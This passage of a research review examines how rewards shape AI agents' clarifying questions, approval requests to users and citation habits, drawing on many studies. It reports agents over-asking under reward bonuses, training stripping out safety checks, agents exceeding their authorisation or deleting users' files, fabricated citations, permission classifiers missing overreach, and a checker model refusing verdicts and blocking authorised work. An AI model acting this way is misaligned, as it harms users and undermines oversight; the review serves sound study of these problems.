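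The 53% is not a measure of needless questions, though. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of the runs where the user had said they wanted to review the work first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% of the runs where the user had told them to go ahead. Many of the questions about things already stated were therefore probably confirmations that the user had requested. (These are close to approval requests, which have their own price.)

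Li, Cao and colleagues also reran GPT-6 Astra with an instruction to ask the user at least one question before acting. On the users' own versions of the tasks, average completion went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the agent took 9.5 more steps per run. On action tasks with complete original instructions, completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, mainly because the simulated user answered questions by making up constraints, such as a year for which the website had no data. Real users would presumably do this less, so the fall is weak evidence of how much harm a question does. But the extra questions also brought no gain on requests that really were incomplete, which is a bad sign for any reward given simply for asking.

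Two earlier studies tested the previous generation of models. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from tasks in three agent benchmarks to make 285 incomplete versions, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on a subset of the same tasks. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

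| Model | MCP-Atlas (Pu) | SWE-Bench Pro (Pu) | TheAgentCompany (Pu) | TheAgentCompany (Gulati) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 81 | 87 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 11 | 79 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

The models keep the same order on TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, but their asking rates differ so much between the two studies that a model's rate means little without a description of the set-up.

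A high rate of asking can also be justified, since agents could reliably work out the missing detail for themselves in only 70 of the 285 versions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code repair tasks, GPT-5.2's questions raised its success from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and stayed at 79%. On MCP-Atlas, both models gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Among runs with questions, a judge model flagged 38% of GPT-5.2's for asking too much, compared with 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. This is decent evidence that some models ask more than they need to in some settings and that others ask too little.

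### Whether the reward is to blame

These studies can't show why the agents ask as they do, because they trained no models and the rewards used to train the commercial ones aren't public. Finding out requires training the same model with and without a reward for asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) did this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous, for example because they ask for an amount without specifying the year. GPT-4o played the user and was given the intended meaning of each question. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B never asked a clarifying question.

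The CIGAsk method adds two rewards to a score for the final answer. One measures how much each reply helps (described below), and the other is a bonus that depends on whether the dataset labels the question as ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

They trained the model with each combination of the two. The answer score in the last column runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the correct answer.

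| Reward | Asks when ambiguous (%) | Asks when clear (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7 | 3.5 | 0.683 |
| With information gain | 17.1 | 3.6 | 0.736 |
| With ambiguity bonus | 76.3 | 16.7 | 0.744 |
| With both | 87.3 | 26.0 | 0.795 |

Adding the bonus to a reward that already included information gain raised the rate of needless asking on clear questions from 3.6% to 26.0%, even though the bonus penalises needless asking. This is the most direct evidence here that a reward can cause over-asking. Clear questions are also much more common than ambiguous ones. If 16% of the test questions are ambiguous, about 61% of the final model's clarifying questions are unnecessary.

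The bonus itself explains part of this. Suppose the policy estimates that a question is ambiguous with probability $p$. Asking earns an average bonus of $0.3p - 0.3(1-p)$, and not asking earns $-0.3p$, so asking earns more whenever $p$ is above one third. A policy that maximizes the bonus will therefore ask about some questions that, by its own estimate, are probably clear. Giving +0.3 instead of 0 for not asking about a clear question would move the threshold to one half. Scaling the whole bonus up or down wouldn't change the threshold, which may be why needless asking didn't rise steadily with the size of the bonus (17.5% at 0.1, 26.0% at 0.3 and 18.8% at 0.5).

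The bonus made the model ask a clarifying question in roughly 30 more cases per 100 and raised the average answer score by 0.059, or about 0.2 per extra question. By the value-of-information rule, the extra questions were worthwhile if each cost less than 0.2, although a model that asked only when the user's question was ambiguous would have done better. All of these figures come from single training runs, and the results depend heavily on the starting model. With the full reward, Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones, and Zephyr-7B on 71.2% and 4.4%. So the bonus made Qwen ask too often, but it doesn't always have that effect.

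### Paying for what a question achieves

The other part of CIGAsk comes closer to the value-of-information rule. Counterfactual information gain compares how probable the correct answer $y^*$ looks to a fixed reference model with and without the user's reply:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{conversation with reply}) - \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{conversation without reply})$$

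If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1, and the reward is 0.3 times the gain, or about 0.33. A vague question earns close to nothing because the reply barely changes that probability. In one example from PACIFIC, the untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?" and the user just repeated the original question. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

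Li, Wu and Meng kept the reference model fixed so that training the policy wouldn't change how its replies were scored. When they scored replies with the current policy instead, the answer score fell to 0.607. The measure also depends on a competent simulated user. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the user, only one of the eight simulated user replies they checked matched the user's intended meaning, and the policy asked for clarification on 46.2% of ambiguous questions, down from 87.3%.

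Information gain subtracts no penalty for asking, and it measures how much a reply helps the reference model rather than the policy. The policy can therefore earn a reward for asking even when it would have answered correctly without the reply. This may be why adding information gain to the bonus raised the rate of asking on clear questions from 16.7% to 26.0%. Without the bonus, information gain left the rate of needless asking unchanged and doubled the rate of useful asking, but only to 17.1%.

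Software work is harder to score this way, because finding out whether a question helped means running an agent through the whole task. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) therefore estimated in advance which questions tend to help. They removed different kinds of detail from software bug reports, had an agent attempt 700 of the incomplete versions, and estimated how much each kind of detail contributed to success. Error messages and other signs of the failure came first, followed by details of how to implement the fix, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. They then trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes clarifying questions for a separate coding agent, with a reward that averages four scores:

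- the share of questions whose answer isn't already in the report;
- the share that differ from the model's other questions, including those about other reports;
- the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the full report contains the information;
- the average importance of the kinds of detail that the questions ask for.

If either of the first two scores falls below 0.5, the later ones don't count. Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that without the first check, the model turns stated facts into questions. When told that a build fails with exit code 1, for example, it asks what exit code the build returns, and the full report naturally contains the answer. Without the second check, it settles on stock questions about software versions that would fit almost any report. The paper gives no figures for either case, but both are what one would expect from a model rewarded for asking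 questions that look good.

In a test on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user, the coding agent solved 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% when it had the full report. It solved 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's, a difference of three reports. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, 41% fewer than GPT-5's 5.1. Removing the answerability score cut success to 24.4%, and removing the importance score cut it to 32.0%.

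CLARITI's reward has no explicit penalty per question. Most of its scores are proportions, so an extra question raises the reward only if it is better than the average of the others. This discourages padding but doesn't guarantee that each question is worth the user's time. Reinforcement learning doubled the number of questions from 1.5 to 3.0, and even after training only 37% of them were about information that the full report contained and the user's version lacked. The simplest remedy would be to subtract a fixed amount for every question while still rewarding useful ones.

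### How much to charge

Pu and colleagues name three costs of asking an agent's user a question: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust if it asks too much. They don't quantify these costs, but one of their experiments shows how a developer might check a value chosen for them. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks with different descriptions of the user. When told that the user was very busy, the model asked 124 questions, and being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 points. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6.

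On a scale where a finished task earns 1, going from 124 to 186 questions added about 0.32 per extra question. Going from 186 to 266 added only about 0.09 per extra question, a difference small enough that it could be noise. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the first increase was worthwhile and the second probably wasn't. The experiment also suggests that a model can adjust to a penalty described in its prompt, so one trained model may be able to serve both busy and patient users.

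Published guidance rules out a cost of zero for needless questions, though it doesn't give developers a value for $c$. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that too much caution is as real a risk as too much harm. They also worry about how narrow rules generalise, and suggest that a model trained always to recommend professional help might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule of always checking what the user means could plausibly have the same effect.

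Users' ratings are an unreliable guide to how heavily to penalize clarifying questions. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant helped 180 people with everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. It first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of every three responses broke a requirement stated in the task, for instance by proposing delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be installed within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also spent an average of 55 seconds reading the responses, compared with 81 seconds in the other group.

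People who were asked questions named the planted error in 30% of faulty responses, compared with 38% in the other group, but that difference could be chance. A clearer difference appeared within the first group, which named 23% of the errors in parts of the plan that a question had covered and 37% of those elsewhere. The covered parts also followed the preferences people had just given, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. In either case, a question can make people check less carefully, so $c$ should include the harm from errors they miss.

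Participants didn't notice this cost. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and rated it higher for understanding what they wanted, and few thought answering had taken much effort. Zheng and colleagues didn't train a reward model on these ratings, but one trained on similar ratings would probably reward asking for its own sake. A developer who collects preferences this way should therefore score the finished task separately and subtract the cost of each question.

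## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

An agent may need the user's approval even when it knows exactly what it is going to do. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent that can involve the user through two separate actions. It uses "clarify" to ask for something missing from the instruction, such as which of several readings the user meant. It uses "call_user" to stop at the critical screen and hand back control when the next step has a consequence, such as a payment or a deletion, that the model isn't entitled to accept on the user's behalf.

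When an agent requests approval, it has already chosen the action. Approval moves responsibility to the user but doesn't make the action safer. The request prevents harm only if the user reads it, sees the problem and says no.

### What an approval request is worth

Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the user wouldn't want the action, and a probability $d$ that they would notice this from the request. If an unwanted action goes ahead, they lose $L$, which is small when the action is easy to undo. If each request costs $c$ in time and attention, it is worth making when

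$$q\,d\,L > c$$

This is the value-of-information rule for a reviewer who may not be paying attention. (It ignores the loss when a user wrongly refuses a good action.)

For example, suppose an agent wants to delete an old folder, and there is a 2% chance that the user still needs it. The user takes half a minute to answer an approval request. If losing the folder would mean 200 minutes of rework and the user catches 90% of mistakes, asking saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 200 = 3.6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If there is a backup that takes 5 minutes to restore, asking saves only 0.09 minutes, so the agent should delete the folder and mention it. If there is no backup but the user clicks "yes" to nearly everything and catches only 10% of mistakes, asking saves 0.4 minutes, which is less than the half minute it takes to answer. The deletion is as dangerous as before, so the agent needs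 some other protection, such as making a backup itself.

Many real mistakes are hard to undo. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where they could tell whether the user recovered, 31% of cases were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. People are more likely to post about disasters, so everyday mistakes are presumably milder.

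In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 77% of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. 98% were more willing to grant read-only access.

There is no single correct list of risky actions, though. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one labelled 45 safe. Agents should therefore give the user's own instructions a lot of weight. Current agents do respond to them. In the PersonaCUABench results from Li and colleagues, discussed earlier, agents asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review first and in 16% when told to act.

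### How carefully users review requests

The hardest term to estimate is $d$, and the largest dataset on it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or modifying files. Because the software's permission settings triggered these prompts, rather than a habit the model learned in training, they are evidence about reviewers and not about rewards. Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to explain why an automatic check should replace most of the prompts.

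Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they do object when there is something substantial to judge.

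In an experiment reported in August, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

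This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention after many requests, but the experiment has two weaknesses. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so people working on real projects may be more careful. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because about 83% of the testers who saw a dangerous command early also missed it.

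Human reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually. For a second group, a model automatically allowed 8 harmless actions and referred the remaining 10 to them. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

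| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model passes on some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The first two groups saw the same 7 unrequested actions. The group with fewer requests spent longer on each request (about 12 seconds, compared with 8) but was no better at stopping those actions. So there is no sign of fatigue within 18 requests, although a coding session can easily produce many more. Yan's requests also described each action in plain language, whereas Claude Code users often have to interpret a shell command.

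The rules blocked the least, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse.

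Too many requests can also lead users to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Zhong and colleagues found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. One person switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial products in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could not inspect or control much.

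### When more requests catch fewer bad actions

If each request makes the next one less likely to get a careful reading, an agent can make its user less safe by asking more. Turan models a reviewer who catches every bad action in the first $C$ requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. For request number $\ell$, the chance of catching a bad action is

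$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\right)$$

Suppose $C = 25$ and an agent performs 200 actions in a day, 10 of them bad. One version of the agent requests approval for the 50 actions it considers riskiest, which include 9 of the bad ones. Another requests approval for 100 actions, which include all 10. In both versions, the bad actions are spread evenly among the requests.

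| | 50 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions the user gets to review | 9 | 10 |
| Average chance of catching each | 87% | 56% |
| Bad actions caught | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Caught at the rates of Anthropic's testers | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Doubling the number of requests gives the user one more bad action to catch, but they catch about two fewer. The last row assumes the user catches 17% of bad actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. The totals in that row are much lower but in the same order.

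The result depends on how well the agent chooses its first 50 requests. If those requests had included only 6 of the bad actions, the user would have caught 5.2 of them, and doubling the requests would have helped slightly. The result also depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. In Turan's simulation with $C = 25$, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

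We can use the same example to estimate the harm from a needless request. Adding one harmless request at the start of the 50-request day moves every later request back by one place. About half of the 9 bad actions come when the reviewer is already tiring, and the reviewer becomes 2 percentage points less likely to catch each of these, so the expected number caught falls by about 0.09. If a missed bad action means 200 minutes of rework, a request that took half a minute to answer also adds an expected 18 minutes of rework. The decline among Anthropic's testers was slower, at about 12 points over 50 prompts. If it was steady, the added rework would be about 4 minutes, still far more than the time spent answering.

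### Why a reward for confirming is easy to exploit

Raters normally see one task at a time, so asking for approval seems to have almost no downside. If the action was a bad idea, the user had a chance to stop it, and if they approved it anyway, the mistake looks like theirs. If the action was fine, the request took only a few seconds to answer. Raters will therefore rarely mark an approved action as wrong, and they can't see that the request was the fiftieth the user had received that day. A reward model trained on these judgements could easily learn to score any request for approval highly.

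Asking users how they feel about the agent may not reveal the problem either. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) warns against automatically maximising users' trust or acceptance, and a 97% approval rate would look like excellent acceptance. The paper sets out a reward with separate penalties for interruptions, questions, faulty actions and loss of privacy.

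A reward that only checks whether the agent asked the user can also reinforce asking too late. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), 313 runs contained both an unauthorised action and a question to the user. In 214 of them (68%), the agent asked only after first exceeding its authority. Asking then may help with the clean-up, but it can't prevent the first violation.

No published experiment appears to show that rewarding confirmation makes a model send more needless approval requests. The closest training method is in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which requires an agent to get the user's explicit approval whenever an ambiguous prompt tells it to use a sensitive tool. The reward depends on whether the agent asked for confirmation and whether it carried out the action. Whether this leads to needless requests would depend on how many harmless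 prompts count as ambiguous. The best reason to expect too many requests is the experiment with clarifying questions described earlier, where a bonus for asking raised needless questions from 3.6% to 26.0%. Approval requests should be at least as prone to overuse, because an agent can ask for approval of any action without having to find a gap in the instruction.

Training can also push agents towards acting without checking. *TAP* (2026) trained agents on tasks where acting directly was harmless about 90% of the time and harmful in the rest. Agents that acted directly finished in fewer steps and earned more reward on average than those that checked first, so GRPO gradually removed the checks. On one of the three benchmarks, all three models ended up violating the constraint in almost every risky episode. If harm occurs in a tenth of episodes, the average reward favours acting directly unless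 the penalty for harm is more than ten times the reward the agent gains by not checking. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) also reports that agents acted without confirmation after training.

Giving credit only for finished tasks can penalise an agent for obeying the user. Li and colleagues looked at 343 action runs that scored lower than runs of the same task with its original, complete instruction. In 138 of them, the agent had correctly stopped because the user wanted a draft or a review, but the checker recorded a failure because nothing had been sent or booked. A policy trained on that checker would learn to skip the review. A bonus for asking for confirmation would hide this mistake but also reward requests that nobody wanted. The better fix is to count a stop as a success when the user has asked for one.

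### Choosing what to send to the user

The simplest way to reduce approvals is to make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo its own commands. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did with the ordinary set-up, and users stepped in less often. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.

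Claude Code's automatic mode also takes reversibility into account. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since version control keeps a record of the edits. A classifier reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project. If it blocks one, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. In the March tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic said then that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

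The classifier did considerably worse in an outside test than Anthropic's figure of 89% would suggest. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that Claude Code's checker missed 67% of 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and wrongly blocked 42% of authorised ones. Adding an explicit statement of what the user had authorised cut these rates to 8% and 2%. Two competing products, Codex and Qwen Code, also improved a great deal. The sample is small, but the size of the change suggests that the main difficulty is working out what the user has already agreed to. Anthropic's testers faced obviously dangerous commands, which are easier for a classifier to identify.

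In the same test, caution would look like an improvement to anyone who counted only the missed unauthorised actions. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code missed only one of the 24. But the model refused to give a verdict on any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. As a result, it also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23 with the original checker.

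For training, this suggests recording what the user has authorised in each task and scoring the agent against that record. The reward should penalise unauthorised actions in proportion to the harm that remains after any attempt to undo them. It should also penalise requests for approval of things the user has already allowed, and give no credit for prevention when a request is made after the action. For severe and irreversible actions, a fixed rule is probably safer than a graded penalty. *Proactive Service Agents* rules out any external action whose authorisation is unknown, but still allows the agent to ask for authorisation.

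The simulated user also needs to be realistic. If it catches every bad action, $d = 1$ and the policy learns to value approval requests about seven times as highly as it should with reviewers like Anthropic's testers. Developers can estimate $d$ for real users by planting known errors in an agent's output and seeing whether people catch them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. A falling rate of disagreement is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the agent has improved or that its users have stopped checking.

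Attempts to reduce needless requests can also make models skip necessary ones. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents asked for confirmation during trivial coding jobs, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and users told them to stop asking. The agents saved notes about this, and the study reports that they later overgeneralised from such harmless exchanges when the stakes were high. Training that penalises requests but includes only trivial actions could have a similar effect, so it should also include serious actions for which failing to ask is penalised much more heavily than asking.

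## Why people and automatic judges reward the number of citations

A citation is useful when its source exists and backs the claim. To check this, a reader has to open the source and find the relevant passage, which can take several minutes. But the reader can see almost immediately that one answer has eight citations and another has two. People who compare answers quickly may therefore reward the number of citations without meaning to, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn the same preference.

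### Votes on answers from web search

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected votes on a public website where people put questions to two anonymous models with web search and chose the better response. In seven weeks they gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. To find out which features went with winning, they fitted the Bradley–Terry model used for reward models to the votes, but with a few measured features in place of the text. If response A exceeds response B by $z_k$ on feature $k$, then

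$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models. Each unit of $z_k$ multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{\beta_k}$. The differences are normalised, so a unit is roughly a typical gap between two responses, not a single citation.

The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which multiplies the odds of winning by 1.23, so a response with more citations would beat an otherwise equal one about 55% of the time. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334. The type of source mattered less, with coefficients of 0.073 for citing technical sites such as Stack Overflow and −0.071 for citing Wikipedia.

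Miroyan and colleagues also checked the citations in about 800 conversations. They used a language model to split each response into claims, compare each claim with the text of the cited page, and label the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting.

| Citations | Coefficient | Odds of winning multiplied by | Chance of winning, up from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.285 | 1.33 | 57.1% |
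| Irrelevant | 0.273 | 1.31 | 56.8% |
| Contradicting | no significant effect | – | – |

Irrelevant citations were thus associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, but this doesn't prove that voters ignore support. These are correlations, and a response with many citations may also be more accurate or cover more ground, as Miroyan and colleagues point out. The "irrelevant" label also included claims that went slightly beyond their source, and a voter might reasonably find such a source useful. Finally, the sample of 800 conversations is small for this purpose. By a rough calculation, each coefficient has a standard error of at least 0.07, so a modest preference for supporting citations could go undetected.

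Still, we can treat these coefficients as a small reward model for training a policy. One unit of supporting citations adds 0.285 to the score, and one unit of irrelevant citations adds 0.273, or 96% as much. The policy would have little reason to look for support, because finding a source that backs a claim is much harder than adding one that merely looks related. It would score highest by adding both kinds of citation, since both raise the score.

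A full reward model reads the whole response, so it could learn to penalise sources that are obviously off topic. But it normally can't open the links. Even if voters had checked every source carefully, the model would learn to reward the number of citations much more easily than it would learn to predict whether an unseen page supports a claim.

### When researchers vote

Experts seem to be less swayed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, where 102 researchers cast 20,832 votes after an hour of training. The number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039, compared with 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim. A unit of supporting citations multiplied the odds of winning by 1.17, and a unit of the bad ones multiplied them by 0.86. A reward fitted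 to these votes would discourage padding, provided the scorer could identify the bad citations.

Besides the difference in voters' expertise, *SciArena* rewrote all responses into a uniform plain-text format, and its questions were narrower than the other platform's. A scientific subject also doesn't guarantee careful voting. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that in votes on literature reviews, responses with more citations consistently scored higher, and a large gap in citation counts was almost decisive.

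Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity by entropy, which is high when a response spreads its citations evenly over many sources. A response that cites eight papers once each scores 3, while one that cites two papers four times each scores 1. With length and content held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised a response's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

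This is the best evidence against the idea that people always reward quantity. It doesn't quite mean that researchers want fewer sources, because when diversity is fixed, extra citations often repeat sources the response has already cited, and readers may find that tedious. A response that added many new sources would raise both the number of citations and their diversity, and by these estimates its chance of winning would fall by a little under 2 points.

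Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a much smaller set of 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level training. Diversity raised a response's chance of winning by 11.7 points, while more citations lowered it by 6.5. These annotators also penalised responses whose inline citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points. So a preference for more citations isn't inevitable, and a developer who wants to avoid it should consider who votes and whether they have the time and knowledge to check sources.

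### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of human voters because it is cheaper. The model usually has no access to the cited sources, so it has to evaluate citations by how they look.

Early studies gave mixed results on whether citations can easily fool automatic judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists "authority bias" among these judges' known faults, as book citations, web references or quotations from famous people can sway their verdicts. But *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that adding genuine references to the end of responses didn't raise the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which often labelled the references unnecessary and marked the response down. Such a list is a crude form of padding, though, and citations within the text may be more effective.

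Hou and colleagues ran four open models as judges on the comparisons that the researchers had voted on. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. On SciArena, a typical advantage in diversity raised the chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with these judges, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers. The four judges differed on the number of citations. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically as a judge, penalised extra citations by 12.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 2.1, while the other two showed no clear preference. If we add the two effects, a response with more citations to more sources would gain about 5 points with Llama and lose about 6 with Skywork. The choice of judge could therefore determine whether a policy learns to pad its answers with citations.

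They also damaged the reference lists in ResearchQA to see which faults the judges would penalise. Shuffling the words in titles or changing publication years lowered a response's chance of winning by 6 to 20 points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for only two judges. Mismatched addresses matter most to a user who clicks on the link, but they are hard to spot without clicking. Impossible future years also lowered the chance of winning by less than plausible but incorrect past years did, which suggests that the judges weren't systematically checking validity.

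Automatic judges agree only modestly with experts overall. On 2,000 votes from SciArena, the best judge, OpenAI's o3, chose the same response as the researcher 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer judges may do better, but without access to the sources they would still have to guess whether the citations support the claims.

Models may also favor citations in more places than people do. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) examined sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "Citation needed". People selected these sentences as deserving a citation 58.7% of the time. All but one of the models selected them substantially more often, and two large models exceeded the human rate by more than 25%. A judge with this tendency could reward citations for claims that most readers would accept without them.

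### Fake citations before and after post-training

If preference data reward the number of citations, models that have gone through post-training should cite more, including when they have nothing real to cite. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this after publicly registering the hypotheses and the analysis. The test used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine, divided equally among three kinds:

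- questions about well-known works, which a competent model should be able to cite;
- questions about obscure works, which exist but have fewer than 50 citations, so the model probably hasn't memorised them;
- questions about works that don't exist, for which any citation is fake.

The main analysis covered twelve checkpoints from three open model families: Tülu 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had a base model (the model before post-training), a version trained on example responses, that version after further training on preference pairs, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered each question as written and with each of three added instructions. One asked for at least two academic citations, one asked for at least three detailed paragraphs but didn't mention sources, and one told the model to admit uncertainty and not guess. Naboulsi checked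 the citations with databases and a language model that could search the web, and counted a response as fabricated if at least one citation was fake.

Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate of the post-trained checkpoints from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to 45%, so length explains a little over a quarter of the increase at most. (The exception was the questions about nonexistent works. Across all checkpoints, a request for a long answer led to fabrication in 68% of responses to these, compared with 61% for a request for citations.)

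The rate for base models fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but they rarely cited anything and mostly ignored requests for citations, so the drop doesn't show that they were more careful. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate instead rose from 48% to 72%. With all fifteen checkpoints included, the rate for post-trained models still rose from 35% to 75%, while the average for base models barely changed.

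The exact percentages are uncertain. In a hand-checked sample, 80% of the citations that the judge labeled fake were fake, and the whole procedure caught 78% of the fakes. One person did all the hand-checking. The original plan was to count any citation matched in the databases as real, but 8 of 20 inspected matches were fake, so Naboulsi had the judge recheck the matches that could affect the results. Without this correction, the increase among post-trained checkpoints would have been smaller but still large, from 32% to 57%.

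For each training stage, the table shows the percentage of responses with any citation, followed by the percentage with at least one fake citation. Both percentages cover all four versions of the prompt.

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21 / 9 | 19 / 9 | 5 / 3 |
| After example responses | 62 / 36 | 67 / 29 | 55 / 34 |
| After preference pairs | 80 / 51 | 84 / 41 | 76 / 49 |
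| Final release | 80 / 53 | 84 / 41 | 76 / 49 |

Post-training made all three models cite far more often, but it made the citations less reliable in only one. Among responses that cited anything, the share with at least one fake citation rose from 44% to 65% in Tülu 3 8B. In OLMo 2 it stayed between 62% and 64%, though the base figures are rough because they come from fewer than 200 citing responses. In Tülu 3 70B it was about 48% both before post-training and in the final release, with a dip in between. Most of the increase in fake citations therefore seems to come from models citing more often without knowing more sources.

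### A scorer that sees only surface features

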